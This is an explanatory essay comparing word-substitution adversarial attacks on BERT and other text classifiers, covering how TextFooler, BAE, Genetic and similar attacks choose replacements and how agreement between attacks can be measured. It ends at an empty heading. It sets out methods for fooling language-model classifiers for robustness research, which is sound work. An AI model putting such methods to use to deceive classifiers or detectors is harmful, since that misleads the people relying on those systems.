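# Whether different adversarial text attacks choose the same substitutions, and what this shows about embeddings

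## How a text attack arrives at a substitution

An adversarial text attack changes a few characters or words of a text so that a language model gives a wrong answer about it, although a human would still read the text in much the same way. Researchers use such attacks to find out how easily a model fails, and sometimes add the altered texts to its training data to make it harder to fool. Most attacks work by substitution, replacing one word or letter with another. Two attacks on the same model and text may change the same word in the same way, or they may make entirely different changes. If they agree, both may have found a weak spot in the model, perhaps in how it represents that word, or they may agree only because attacks often share word lists. To tell these explanations apart, we first need to know where a substitution comes from.

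### The model under attack and its vectors

The model that an attack tries to fool, called the victim model, is usually a text classifier. It reads a text and gives a probability to each of a fixed set of labels, such as positive and negative for film reviews. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) compares several attacks on the review "This film offers many delights and surprises." The victim model was a version of BERT, a language model from Google, trained further to judge sentiment. It labelled the review positive, so an attack succeeds if the model labels the altered version negative.

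A model first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, depending on the model. Because the model computes with numbers, it then converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. In this literature, the attacked models that use whole words as tokens typically have embeddings of 200 or 300 numbers.

The common measure of how alike two vectors u and v are is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

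cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In an invented example with two-number vectors, "film" is (4, 3), "movie" is (3, 4) and "Tuesday" is (−3, 4). Then "film" and "movie" have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while "film" and "Tuesday" have a similarity of 0. The words in a vocabulary that are most similar to "film" are its nearest neighbours, and many attacks treat them as synonyms.

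### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt 16 published attacks in one software library by splitting each attack into four parts. The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. The transformation supplies a candidate list for each word, containing the replacements that the attack may consider. Constraints are tests that an edit must pass, such as a minimum similarity or the same part of speech. The search method picks which positions to change and which replacements to use from the candidate lists.

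*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field along the same lines, because many attacks differ in only one part. Two attacks with different names may therefore draw their candidates from the same source, in which case some of the agreement between their substitutions comes from that source.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that the film review can illustrate. TextFooler aims to make the victim model give any wrong label, which here is "negative". Its search begins by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the victim's probability for "positive" falls. Deleting "film", for example, leaves "This offers many delights and surprises". TextFooler ranks the words' importance by these falls and works down the ranking, skipping function words such as "the".

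When TextFooler reaches "film", it collects up to 50 of the nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, all with a cosine similarity to "film" above 0.7. A candidate must have the same part of speech as "film". The sentence containing it must stay close to the sentence before the change, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. TextFooler then runs the victim model on the sentence with each remaining candidate in place. If some candidates flip the label, it chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. If none does, it uses the candidate that lowers the victim's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

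The attack replaced "film" with "flick", and the finished text in Garg and Ramakrishnan's example reads "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises." The first three of the four replacements only weakened the positive label, and the last one changed it. "Citations" is an odd replacement for "offers" to pass a part-of-speech check, but the settings that Morris and colleagues list for TextFooler let nouns and verbs replace each other, which would allow this swap. Their version also lowers the minimum word similarity from 0.7 to 0.5, so two versions of the same attack can have different candidate lists.

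### The attacks that recur

Nine attacks come up again and again in the comparisons, and the source of candidates is the clearest way to sort them.

Some attacks choose substitutes using hand-built dictionaries. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of word senses. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) introduces SememePSO, which uses HowNet, a database that labels each sense of a word with some of about 2,000 elementary units of meaning, called sememes. One word may replace another if a sense of the first has the same labels as a sense of the second. SememePSO searches through these substitutions with a method called particle swarm optimization, which keeps 60 altered copies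 of the text and gradually changes them to resemble the best versions found so far.

The genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) looks up neighbours in a table of word vectors, as TextFooler does, and considers at most eight per word. It uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words, then picks the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. It too keeps a population of 60 altered texts. In each round, it forms new texts by mixing the words of two parents, favouring the more successful ones, and then makes one further change.

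A third source is a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, hides a word and takes BERT's 50 likeliest guesses. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word visible while BERT makes its predictions, because if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. Both attacks can produce a word's opposite, since it also fits the context. For "good" in "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad". Garg and Ramakrishnan rely on the sentence-similarity check to remove such cases. Li and colleagues use a dictionary to filter out antonyms when the task is sentiment classification.

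The remaining attacks edit characters or use the victim model directly. DeepWordBug, from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), finds the tokens that most affect the victim's output and misspells them slightly. *TextBugger* (2018) edits characters too, though the version in the TextAttack library can also replace a word with one of its five nearest neighbours. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) needs access to the victim's internals because it uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token change would increase the victim's error.

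| Attack | First released | Described by | Source of candidates | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | December 2017 | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Victim's gradients, over characters or words | Beam search (extends several of the best partial edits at once) |
| DeepWordBug | January 2018 | Gao and colleagues | Character edits | Greedy, by importance ranking |
| Genetic | April 2018 | Alzantot and colleagues | Neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | Genetic algorithm |
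| TextBugger | December 2018 | *TextBugger* | Character edits and some word neighbours | Greedy, by importance ranking |
| PWWS | July 2019 | Ren and colleagues | WordNet synonyms | Greedy, by a word's importance and the effect of its best swap |
| TextFooler | July 2019 | Jin and colleagues | Neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | Greedy, by importance ranking |
| SememePSO | October 2019 | Zang and colleagues | HowNet | Particle swarm |
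| BAE | April 2020 | Garg and Ramakrishnan | BERT's guesses, word hidden | Greedy, by importance ranking |
| BERT-Attack | April 2020 | Li and colleagues | BERT's guesses, word visible | Greedy, by importance ranking |

These attacks are old for the field but still in use. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras used Genetic, TextFooler, BAE and one character attack to alter film reviews. TextFooler cut their BERT classifier's accuracy from about 91% to 16%. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents a new attack with the same general design, pairing a genetic search with an outside table of word vectors.

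### Counter-fitted vectors

Genetic and TextFooler use word vectors that have been specially modified. Ordinary vectors, such as GloVe, which Stanford researchers published in 2014, are built from counts of which words occur together in large collections of text. The method relies on words with similar meanings appearing in similar contexts, but opposites also appear in similar contexts. People write "an expensive restaurant" and "an inexpensive restaurant" in almost the same surroundings, so the two words end up with very similar vectors.

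*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of several words in GloVe. The five nearest to "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest to "east" is "west". An attack that used these neighbours as substitutes would include "inexpensive" among its candidates for replacing "expensive", and that substitution would change the meaning of the text.

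Counter-fitting moves the vectors after training. It starts from lists of known antonyms and synonyms and adjusts the whole table so as to make a sum of three penalties small. Write d for the distance between two words in the original table and d′ for their distance in the adjusted one, where distance means 1 minus cosine similarity. With the settings that the inventors used, the penalties are:

- for each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d′), which disappears once the two vectors stand at right angles or further apart;
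- for each synonym pair, d′ itself, which disappears only when the vectors point the same way;
- for each word and each of its original close neighbours, max(0, d′ − d), which grows when the two drift apart.

The three are weighted equally. The last one preserves information from text in the original table by penalising neighbours that move apart, but it doesn't penalise them for moving closer together. After the procedure, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

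The lists held 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, less than one pair per word. Much of the adjusted embedding table therefore still reflects the original co-occurrence counts, along with the indirect influence of the listed words. Before counter-fitting, the neighbours of "British" were "American", "Australian", "Britain", "European" and "England". Afterwards they were "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain". The rival nationalities are gone, but hardly any of the new neighbours could replace "British" in a sentence. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes a later method, *Attract-Repel*, which addresses one weakness by taking other words' vectors into account whenever it moves a pair. The attacks in the table still use counter-fitting.

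The treatment also doesn't help with words that have several senses. Roth and colleagues point out that such a table has one point per word, whatever the word means in a given sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a lookup of this kind may replace "poor" with "broke".

Counter-fitted tables also differ in the vectors they start from. Alzantot and colleagues started from GloVe. The TextAttack library uses a counter-fitted version of Paragram, a set of vectors trained on paraphrases, for both Genetic and TextFooler. On a standard test of similarity judgements, Mrkšić and colleagues report a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.58 for counter-fitted GloVe and 0.74 for counter-fitted Paragram.

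### The attack's space and the victim's space

An attack with TextFooler or Genetic involves two embedding spaces. The attack's embedding space is the table it uses to find similar words, and the victim's embedding space is the set of vectors that represent the victim's input. Alzantot and colleagues state that their table "is independent of the embeddings used by victim models". Their victims used ordinary GloVe vectors, as did two of the three classifiers that Jin and colleagues attacked. The third, BERT, used its own learned vectors, which it adjusts to the context of each word.

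"Inexpensive" may lie right beside "expensive" in a victim model's GloVe embeddings, yet the attack will not propose the swap, because counter-fitting has pushed the two words apart. The synonym list used in counter-fitting may also have pulled together two words that are far apart in the victim's embeddings. Swapping them is a small step in the attack's space but a large one in the victim's, which could be why the swap works. For similar reasons, Morris and colleagues expected their own victims, trained on plain GloVe, to be less robust to counter-fitted swaps than the victims in the BAE experiments, which had been trained on counter-fitted vectors. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running one attack on matched victims of both kinds.

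The embedding space an attack uses can also affect which word it changes. Genetic picks the word at random, with probability proportional to the number of neighbours the word has within a fixed distance in the counter-fitted table. Words with many neighbours are therefore more likely to be picked, before the attack takes any account of the victim's output.

Attacks that use BERT to propose words have no separate table of this kind. When the victim is also BERT, the two spaces are less distinct, because proposer and victim began as the same model. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that this weakens the attack, since words that BERT proposes may not disturb its internal representations very much. On one set of film reviews, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy to 30.7%, while the form of BAE that only replaces words cut it to 44.1%. Against an older type of network the two were nearly level,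 with TextFooler cutting accuracy to 25.5% and BAE to 24.2%. On a task of sorting questions by type, however, BAE did better than TextFooler against BERT too.

HotFlip is the only attack in the table that takes its candidates from the victim's own response to its input vectors. Its word-level version can still depend on a separate embedding space, because it requires each replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original word. The TextAttack library measures that similarity using counter-fitted embeddings.

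### What "the same substitution" can mean

Garg and Ramakrishnan also ran the version of BAE that replaces words on the film review. It produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", which the classifier also labeled negative. Whether BAE and TextFooler made the same substitution depends on which features of the substitutions one compares.

The two attacks chose no replacements in common. "Film" became "flick" in one text and "movie" in the other, and "many" became "disparate" in one and "enough" in the other.

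The positions overlap much more. BAE changed two words, and TextFooler changed those two and two others, so the Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets) is 2/4. In so short a sentence, this overlap could easily arise by chance. Apart from "this" and "and", there are only five words to change, and two picked at random would both be among TextFooler's four 60% of the time. Comparing positions also allows a character attack to be compared with a word attack. The two never produce the same replacement, but they can change the same word, as when one misspells "film" and the other replaces it with "flick".

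Attacks can also make different substitutions because they have different candidates to choose from. TextFooler looks up the same neighbours for "film" in every text and then filters them with its constraints, whereas BAE's candidates depend on the sentence, including any words that BAE has already changed. If "movie" was on both lists, both attacks could have chosen it, but they chose differently. If TextFooler's constraints had already removed it, the attacks could not both have chosen "movie", whatever the victim model did.

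## Setting up a fair comparison and measuring agreement

Published comparisons of attacks usually report how often each attack succeeds and how many words it changes, but these numbers don't show whether two attacks make the same edits. For example, *PivotAttack* (2026) compares eight attacks, with a limit of 100 queries to the victim model, on a task where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, the attacks' success rates ranged from 22.1% to 25.8% and the share of words they changed ranged from 7.6% to 8.8%, but they could have made the same edits or completely different ones.

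To find out, one has to compare the edits themselves, text by text:

1. Fix the victim model, the texts, the constraints and the edit budget.
2. Run each attack on every text.
3. Keep the texts on which both attacks succeed, and report how many that leaves out.
4. Score the agreement between candidate lists, between positions and between replacements, and set each score beside the agreement that chance would produce.

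### Fixing the constraints and the budget

Every attack should target the same trained model, because two classifiers of the same type can still differ in which words affect their predictions. The edit budget limits the number of changed words and usually the number of queries. *SemRoDe* (2024), which proposes a way of training models to withstand word substitutions, holds every attack to the same limits: at most 30% of the words changed, a sentence similarity above 0.84, and no more queries than the number of words times the number of candidates per word.

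Constraints matter at least as much as the budget. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for Genetic, but TextFooler had both a different search method and looser constraints. It accepted replacements with a word similarity of 0.5, while Genetic required 0.75. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) separated the two explanations by running both search methods under TextFooler's constraints and then under much stricter ones. The stricter constraints required a word similarity of at least 0.9, a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and no new errors that a grammar checker could detect. They had chosen the two similarity thresholds by asking people whether the changes preserved the meaning. The attacks targeted a BERT classifier, using 1,000 film reviews.

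| Constraints | Search method | Attacks that succeeded | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic's | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic's | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Genetic's search did slightly better under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's higher reported success comes from its looser constraints, not its search. Swapping the search method changed the success rate by less than 4 percentage points, while tightening the constraints lowered it by more than 80. Most of that drop came from the word-similarity threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold from the strict version of TextFooler, success rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence check raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check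 raised it to 11.6%. The experiment used one victim model and one set of reviews, and it did not record whether the two searches changed the same words. But the threshold also limits which replacements an attack can choose.

Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, extended the approach to eight attacks. They divided each attack into a search method and a search space, which consists of the candidate source and all the constraints. They kept each attack's search method and replaced its search space with one of two standard ones. The strict space takes 20 candidates per word from HowNet, requires very high sentence similarity and doesn't allow changes to function words. The permissive space takes 20 candidates per word from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and has no constraints. The success rates below are for five of the eight attacks, tested on news articles,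 again with BERT as the victim model.

| Attack | Its own search space | Strict space | Permissive space |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 17.9% | 9.7% | 81.6% |
| TextFooler | 50.6% | 8.3% | 85.2% |
| PWWS | 46.5% | 20.8% | 82.1% |
| Genetic | 26.0% | 14.8% | 37.2% |
| SememePSO | 56.8% | 25.6% | 94.0% |

BAE and TextFooler both work down an importance ranking. With their own search spaces they are 33 points apart, but in either shared space the gap is less than 4 points, so nearly all of it came from the candidates and constraints. Zhan and colleagues argue that the search space generally matters much more than the search method. Their results for Genetic and SememePSO fit that claim less well, since the two are still 57 points apart in the permissive space. (To save time, Zhan and colleagues ran both with 10 altered texts for 10 rounds, well below the original settings.)

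Agreement between attacks can also be measured one component at a time. If two attacks with the same search space make different edits, the difference comes from the search method, whereas if they share a search method but use different candidate sources, it comes from the sources. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) makes a partly controlled comparison by applying the same constraints to attacks with different candidate sources and search methods. Running two attacks exactly as published shows only the combined effect of these differences.

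Copying a threshold from one paper to another is risky because papers state similarity limits in different units. Zhan and colleagues list a word-similarity limit of 0.5 for Genetic rather than 0.75, but the two figures probably describe the same limit. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two words equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so a squared distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.75. The sentence limit in *SemRoDe*, a maximum angle of 0.5 radians, has the same problem. *SemRoDe* converts the angle to a similarity of 1 − 0.5/π, or 0.84, whereas its cosine is 0.88.

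### Keeping the texts that both attacks fool

A failed attack has often changed every word its budget allowed, so the positions it changed will overlap with those of almost any other attack. This is a good reason to score only the texts on which both attacks succeed, although doing so excludes many texts. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) used the same restriction when comparing the quality of altered texts.

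Raina and Gales (2023) report success rates in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* that can be used to estimate the loss. TextFooler succeeded on 80.7% of the film reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, and BAE succeeded on 63.9%. Both attacks must therefore have succeeded on between 44.6% and 63.9% of these reviews, so a comparison limited to that overlap would drop at least a third of the reviews and possibly more than half. At least one of four attacks (these two, PWWS and an improved version of Genetic) succeeded on 96.1% of the reviews.

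Raina and Gales conclude that different attacks succeed on different texts. At least one of the four attacks succeeded on 96.1% of the reviews, but this is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it looks. If the attacks had succeeded independently of each other, the figure would have been 99.7%. All four failed on 3.9% of the reviews, about 13 times the share that independence predicts, so some texts are hard for every attack. Their more persuasive evidence comes from ranking texts by the smallest change each attack needed. The rankings for TextFooler and BAE had a correlation below 0.2 for all three victim models and both datasets they tried.

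The texts that remain are the easier ones, which can inflate agreement. If the victim's label for a review depends almost entirely on the word "dull", any competent attack will change "dull". When the evidence is spread over many words, two attacks have more ways to differ, but one is also more likely to fail, which removes the review from the comparison. It helps to report agreement separately by the number of edits a text needed. For attacks that work down a ranking, one can also compare the first edit on every text, including those where the attack later failed.

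### The formulas

Write C_A(w) for the candidate list that attack A has for the word w, and P_A for the set of positions that A changes in a text. E_A is the set of its edits, each written as a pair of a position and a replacement. The bars count the members of a set, ∩ means the members that two sets share, and ∪ means the members of either. The scores for attacks A and B are:

- candidate agreement: |C_A(w) ∩ C_B(w)| / |C_A(w) ∪ C_B(w)|
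- position agreement: |P_A ∩ P_B| / |P_A ∪ P_B|
- edit agreement: |E_A ∩ E_B| / |E_A ∪ E_B|
- replacement agreement: |E_A ∩ E_B| / |P_A ∩ P_B|

The first three are Jaccard indices. The last is the share of common positions at which both attacks chose the same replacement. For BAE and TextFooler on the film review in the previous section, position agreement is 2/4, while edit agreement and replacement agreement are both 0. If BAE had replaced "film" with "flick", as TextFooler did, the attacks would have shared one of five distinct edits, giving an edit agreement of 0.2 and a replacement agreement of 1/2.

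Edit agreement alone is hard to interpret, because it can be low when attacks change different positions or when they choose different replacements at the same positions. Replacement agreement isolates the second case, but it is undefined for a text in which the attacks share no positions. One solution is to divide the total number of matching replacements by the total number of shared positions across all texts.

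Candidate agreement also has to be averaged, and *SemRoDe* does this by taking the mean of the index over all the words that two vocabularies share. This gives rare words as much weight as common ones, so an average over the words in the attacked texts is closer to what the attacks look up. Attacks that take their candidates from BERT need their lists computed within each sentence anyway.

#### Lists of unequal length

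A Jaccard index can only reach 1 if the two sets are the same size, and candidate lists rarely are. According to Zhan and colleagues, PWWS and SememePSO set no limit and take every substitute listed in their dictionaries for a word. Even if all eight of Genetic's candidates for a word are on TextFooler's list of 50, the index is 8/50, or 0.16, which a reader could easily mistake for strong disagreement. Cutting both lists to their top eight removes the problem. For unranked lists, one can divide the number of shared candidates by the length of the shorter list.

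Position sets have the same limit. An attack that changes two words and one that changes nine can have an agreement of at most 2/9. The length of the candidate list also affects how many words an attack changes, because an attack with more candidates can often find a stronger replacement and stop sooner. When Zhan and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 10 to 50 and kept everything else the same, the number of changed words fell by 15%. Success also depends on list length. In *SemRoDe*, a BERT classifier's accuracy after a TextFooler attack was 75.8% with one candidate per word, 33.8% with 10 and 13.8% with 50.

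#### Inflected forms

If one attack replaces "film" with "movie" and another with "movies", a program that compares strings counts a disagreement. Reducing each word to its dictionary form before scoring fixes this, but it also hides edits that only inflect the original word, so those edits need a separate category. Under the strict constraints of Morris and colleagues, one such edit, changing "film" to "films", was enough to flip BERT's label for one review.

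*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) found that about 3.8% of the 26,600 replacements PWWS made in news articles were inflected or derived forms of the original word. Among 30 candidates for a word, an average of 1.55 were such forms in counter-fitted vectors, 1.19 in BERT's guesses with the word visible, and 0.57 with the word hidden. These numbers are small, but they leave out pairs like "movie" and "movies", where two candidates are forms of each other. Raising the similarity threshold makes the problem worse because it removes true synonyms first. Chiang and Lee found that these tend to be further from the original word in counter-fitted vectors than its inflected forms are.

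### The chance baseline

Two attacks that pick positions at random will sometimes pick the same ones. Suppose a text has n words that the attacks may change, and attack A changes a of them and attack B changes b. The probability that they share exactly k positions is

P(k) = C(a, k) · C(n − a, b − k) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. Sharing k positions gives a Jaccard index of k / (a + b − k), and the baseline is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities.

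If attacks A and B each change two words in a 20-word text, there are 190 possible pairs of positions for B. One matches A's pair exactly (index 1), 36 share one position with it (index 1/3) and 153 share none (index 0). If B picks its pair at random, the expected index is (1 + 36/3) / 190 = 13/190, or about 0.07. The example is realistic because the film reviews that Morris and colleagues used averaged 20 words, and their strict attacks changed about 11% of the words.

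The baseline depends on every quantity in the formula. Under TextFooler's looser constraints, the attacks changed nearly four words per review, which raises the expected index to about 0.12. If function words make up half of the text and neither attack may change them, two changes per attack give a baseline of 0.14. Longer texts can have a higher or lower baseline. Chiang and Lee report that TextFooler changes about 9 of 38.6 words in a news article, and two random attacks at that rate would score about 0.14. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), texts averaging 1,972 words needed changes to only 4.8% of their words, which gives a baseline near 0.025. A position agreement of 0.14 would therefore be no better than chance on the news articles but more than five times chance on the long texts, so one should compute the baseline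 for each text separately and then average.

The baseline for replacements is simpler. Two random picks from a shared list of 50 words agree 2% of the time. If the lists differ, the probability is the number of shared candidates divided by the product of the two lengths, so two lists of 50 with ten words in common give 10/2,500, or 0.4%. These calculations should use the lists that remain after the constraints are applied. With three words left in a shared list, random picks agree a third of the time. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) consider the constraints in the standard TextAttack benchmarks too strict for meaningful research. For edit agreement in the 20-word example, with a shared list of 50 for every word, the baseline is about 0.001.

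This baseline corrects for what the attacks were allowed to do, but not for similarities in how they choose among the allowed changes, such as starting with the word whose deletion lowers the victim model's confidence most. Agreement above the baseline may therefore come from the victim model or from two attacks using almost the same ranking rule.

### Running the same attack twice

For attacks that make random choices, such as Genetic and SememePSO, agreement between two runs with different seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) is a better standard than perfect agreement. The two runs can produce different edits, and their agreement shows how much disagreement randomness alone causes. Published experiments rarely report this agreement. *SemRoDe* reports one run with a fixed seed, and Zhan and colleagues report the average of two runs. Attacks that work down an importance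 ranking are deterministic, as Yoo and colleagues note, so a repeat run makes the same edits and the agreement is 1.

The repeat score is a reference point rather than a strict maximum, because an attack can agree with a different attack more often than with its own repeat runs. For example, if an attack replaces "film" with "movie" in 60% of its runs and with "flick" in the other 40%, two of its runs agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A different attack that always chooses "movie" agrees with it 60% of the time.

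With both references available, one can place an observed score between them:

(observed − chance) / (repeat − chance)

If two attacks have a position agreement of 0.30, chance gives 0.07 and repeated runs of the randomised attack give 0.45, the result is (0.30 − 0.07)/(0.45 − 0.07), or about 0.6. The two attacks' agreement above chance is therefore about 60% of that between repeated runs of the same attack, which is stronger agreement than 0.30 looks on its own.

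## Comparing the candidate words each attack is offered

An attack can only use replacements on its candidate list, so two attacks may choose different words just because their lists differ. An appendix to *SemRoDe* measures this difference most directly. It compares the candidate sources of four attacks: WordNet for PWWS, counter-fitted vectors for TextFooler, BERT's predictions for BERT-Attack and plain GloVe vectors for TextBugger. In the paper's experiments, the four attacks use the same search method and differ only in the source of their candidates.

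### Similar vocabularies, different lists

The appendix counts how many words each pair of sources has in common, then averages the Jaccard index of their candidate lists over those words. (The text of the appendix refers to its two tables of results in swapped order, so a reader who follows it will take one for the other.)

| Sources | Words in both vocabularies | Share of the smaller vocabulary | Mean index of the lists | Highest index for one word |
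|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted and WordNet | 31,233 | 47.5% | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| Counter-fitted and BERT | 20,994 | 68.8% | 3.6% | 38% |
| Counter-fitted and GloVe | 62,951 | 95.8% | 10.4% | 73% |
| WordNet and BERT | 14,510 | 47.5% | 2% | 11.3% |
| WordNet and GloVe | 55,666 | 37.8% | 2.4% | 22% |
| BERT and GloVe | 22,877 | 75% | 9% | 81.8% |

Nearly every word in the counter-fitted table is also in GloVe, yet the two sources' lists have a mean index of only 10.4%. The neighbours of "British" given earlier are typical. Only "Britain" is among both the five nearest words in GloVe and the five nearest after counter-fitting, which gives an index of 1/9, or 11%.

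GloVe and the counter-fitted table share 62,951 words, which is 95.8% of the counter-fitted table but only 15.7% of GloVe's 400,000 words. This difference is probably why *SemRoDe* calls the vocabulary overlap minimal in its abstract but significant in its appendix.

Agreement with BERT is low partly because its vocabulary lacks 68% of the words in the counter-fitted table. The vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, some of which are only pieces of words. If a word's 50 counter-fitted neighbours were a random sample of the table, about 16 of them would be in BERT's vocabulary, so the index could be at most 16/84, or 19%. The measured index is only 3.6%, so most of the disagreement must come from how the sources rank words that both contain.

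The 10.4% may include more than the effect of counter-fitting. *SemRoDe* calls its table counter-fitted GloVe, but it uses the same name for the table in the TextAttack library, and that table started from Paragram. If the two tables are the same, the 10.4% also includes the difference between Paragram and GloVe.

### From percentages to words

If two lists both have n words and their Jaccard index is J, the number of words they share is

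s = 2nJ / (1 + J)

The attacks in *SemRoDe* take 50 candidates per word. At that length, an index of 10.4% means two lists share about nine words, 9% means about eight, and 3.6% means three or four. The highest value in the table, 81.8%, means 45 shared words. These conversions are approximate because at least some of the lists must have had a different length. Two lists of exactly 50 can't produce the reported index of 73%, since 42 shared words give 72.4% and 43 give 75.4%.

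An overlap of nine words out of 50 is low, because an attack that picked uniformly at random from one list would choose a shared word less than a fifth of the time. But it is far above chance, since two lists of 50 picked at random from the 62,951 words common to GloVe and the counter-fitted table would share 0.04 words on average. The two sources therefore capture some of the same relations between words.

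The conversion fails for WordNet because its lists are short. Zang and colleagues counted the substitutes that each source gave for the words in three datasets, and WordNet averaged between 3.1 and 3.6 per word. Suppose WordNet lists three words and the counter-fitted table lists 50. Even if all three are on the longer list, the index is only 3/50, or 6%. A mean of 1.6% then corresponds to about 0.8 shared words, or 28% of the WordNet list. By that measure, counter-fitted vectors agree more with WordNet than with GloVe, with which they share nine words out of 50, or 18%. This is only an illustration, because the average mixes words that have many synonyms with words that have one or none. Dividing the number of shared words by the length of the shorter list would show which pair agrees more, but the appendix doesn't report that figure. Some WordNet lists must be much longer than three, since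 the maximum index of 23.4% requires at least 12 words shared with a list of 50.

These averages also don't directly describe attacked texts, because they weight rare words as heavily as common ones. For the BERT rows, the appendix doesn't explain how the lists were obtained for words without a sentence. Giving BERT the isolated word, or looking up neighbours among BERT's input vectors, would produce a fixed list that BERT-Attack never uses.

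An attack's name doesn't always identify the source of its candidate words either. *SemRoDe* points out that TextBugger originally used GloVe but uses counter-fitted vectors in the TextAttack library. Before any constraints apply, the library version's five neighbours for a word should therefore all be among TextFooler's 50, whereas the original version's list would be very different. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts TextFooler to lower the confidence that language models state in their answers. Its version takes synonyms from WordNet and uses GloVe to measure how similar they are, so its candidates have more in common with PWWS's than with the original TextFooler's.

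### What each source counts as near

The sources offer different candidates because each uses a different measure of similarity. WordNet matches words that share a dictionary sense, even if the sentence doesn't use that sense. HowNet matches words that share sememe labels, though such words aren't always synonyms. GloVe matches words that appear in similar contexts, a measure that counter-fitting only partly corrects. BERT proposes words that fit the particular sentence.

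Zang and colleagues give the example of "pie" in a film review that mentions a "pie dish". WordNet has no synonyms for it. The genetic attack's source, which combines counter-fitted neighbours with a language model, gives "tart", "pizza", "apple", "shoemaker", "cake" and "cheesecake". HowNet gives 63 words, including "pizza" and "cake" but also "popcorn" and "ham". "Shoemaker" is probably there because "cobbler" can mean a fruit pie or a person who mends shoes, and a table with one vector per word can't separate the two meanings.

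A longer example comes from Chiang and Lee, who print full lists of 30 candidates for "Sets" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". Some of the words are:

- counter-fitted vectors: "defines", "establishes", "determines", "gambling", "toys", "jeux";
- BERT with the word hidden: "google", "first", "announced", "possible", "larsen";
- BERT with the word visible: "announces", "establishes", "determines", "begins", "lists".

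The counter-fitted list includes words for fixing something and words about games and betting, two of them French. When the word is hidden, BERT has little evidence that a verb meaning "fix" was there, and many of its predictions are names, numbers or function words. Most of its predictions are verbs in the right form when the word is visible.

The counter-fitted list shares three words with the visible-word list ("determines", "establishes" and "set"), an index of 3/57, or 5%. It shares none with the hidden-word list. The two BERT lists share only "announced" and "of", an index of 3%. Hiding this word therefore changed BERT's list about as much as switching to another source would. For "Team" in the same headline, the two BERT lists share six words, including "team" itself. Two words from one headline can't establish a general rate, but they show that BAE and BERT-Attack may have very different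 candidates even though both use BERT.

Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, describe the same contrast from their trials. When they hid the word, the model tended to suggest words that suited the context but could be far from the original meaning, whereas when they left it visible, the model mostly returned synonyms and other forms of the same word. Their method gives the model the sentence twice, once intact and once with the word hidden, to get some of the benefit of both. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) makes a similar distinction between counter-fitted vectors and BERT. Counter-fitted vectors are more likely to supply synonyms but can make the text incoherent, while BERT keeps the sentence fluent but may lose its meaning.

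### How many of the candidates are synonyms

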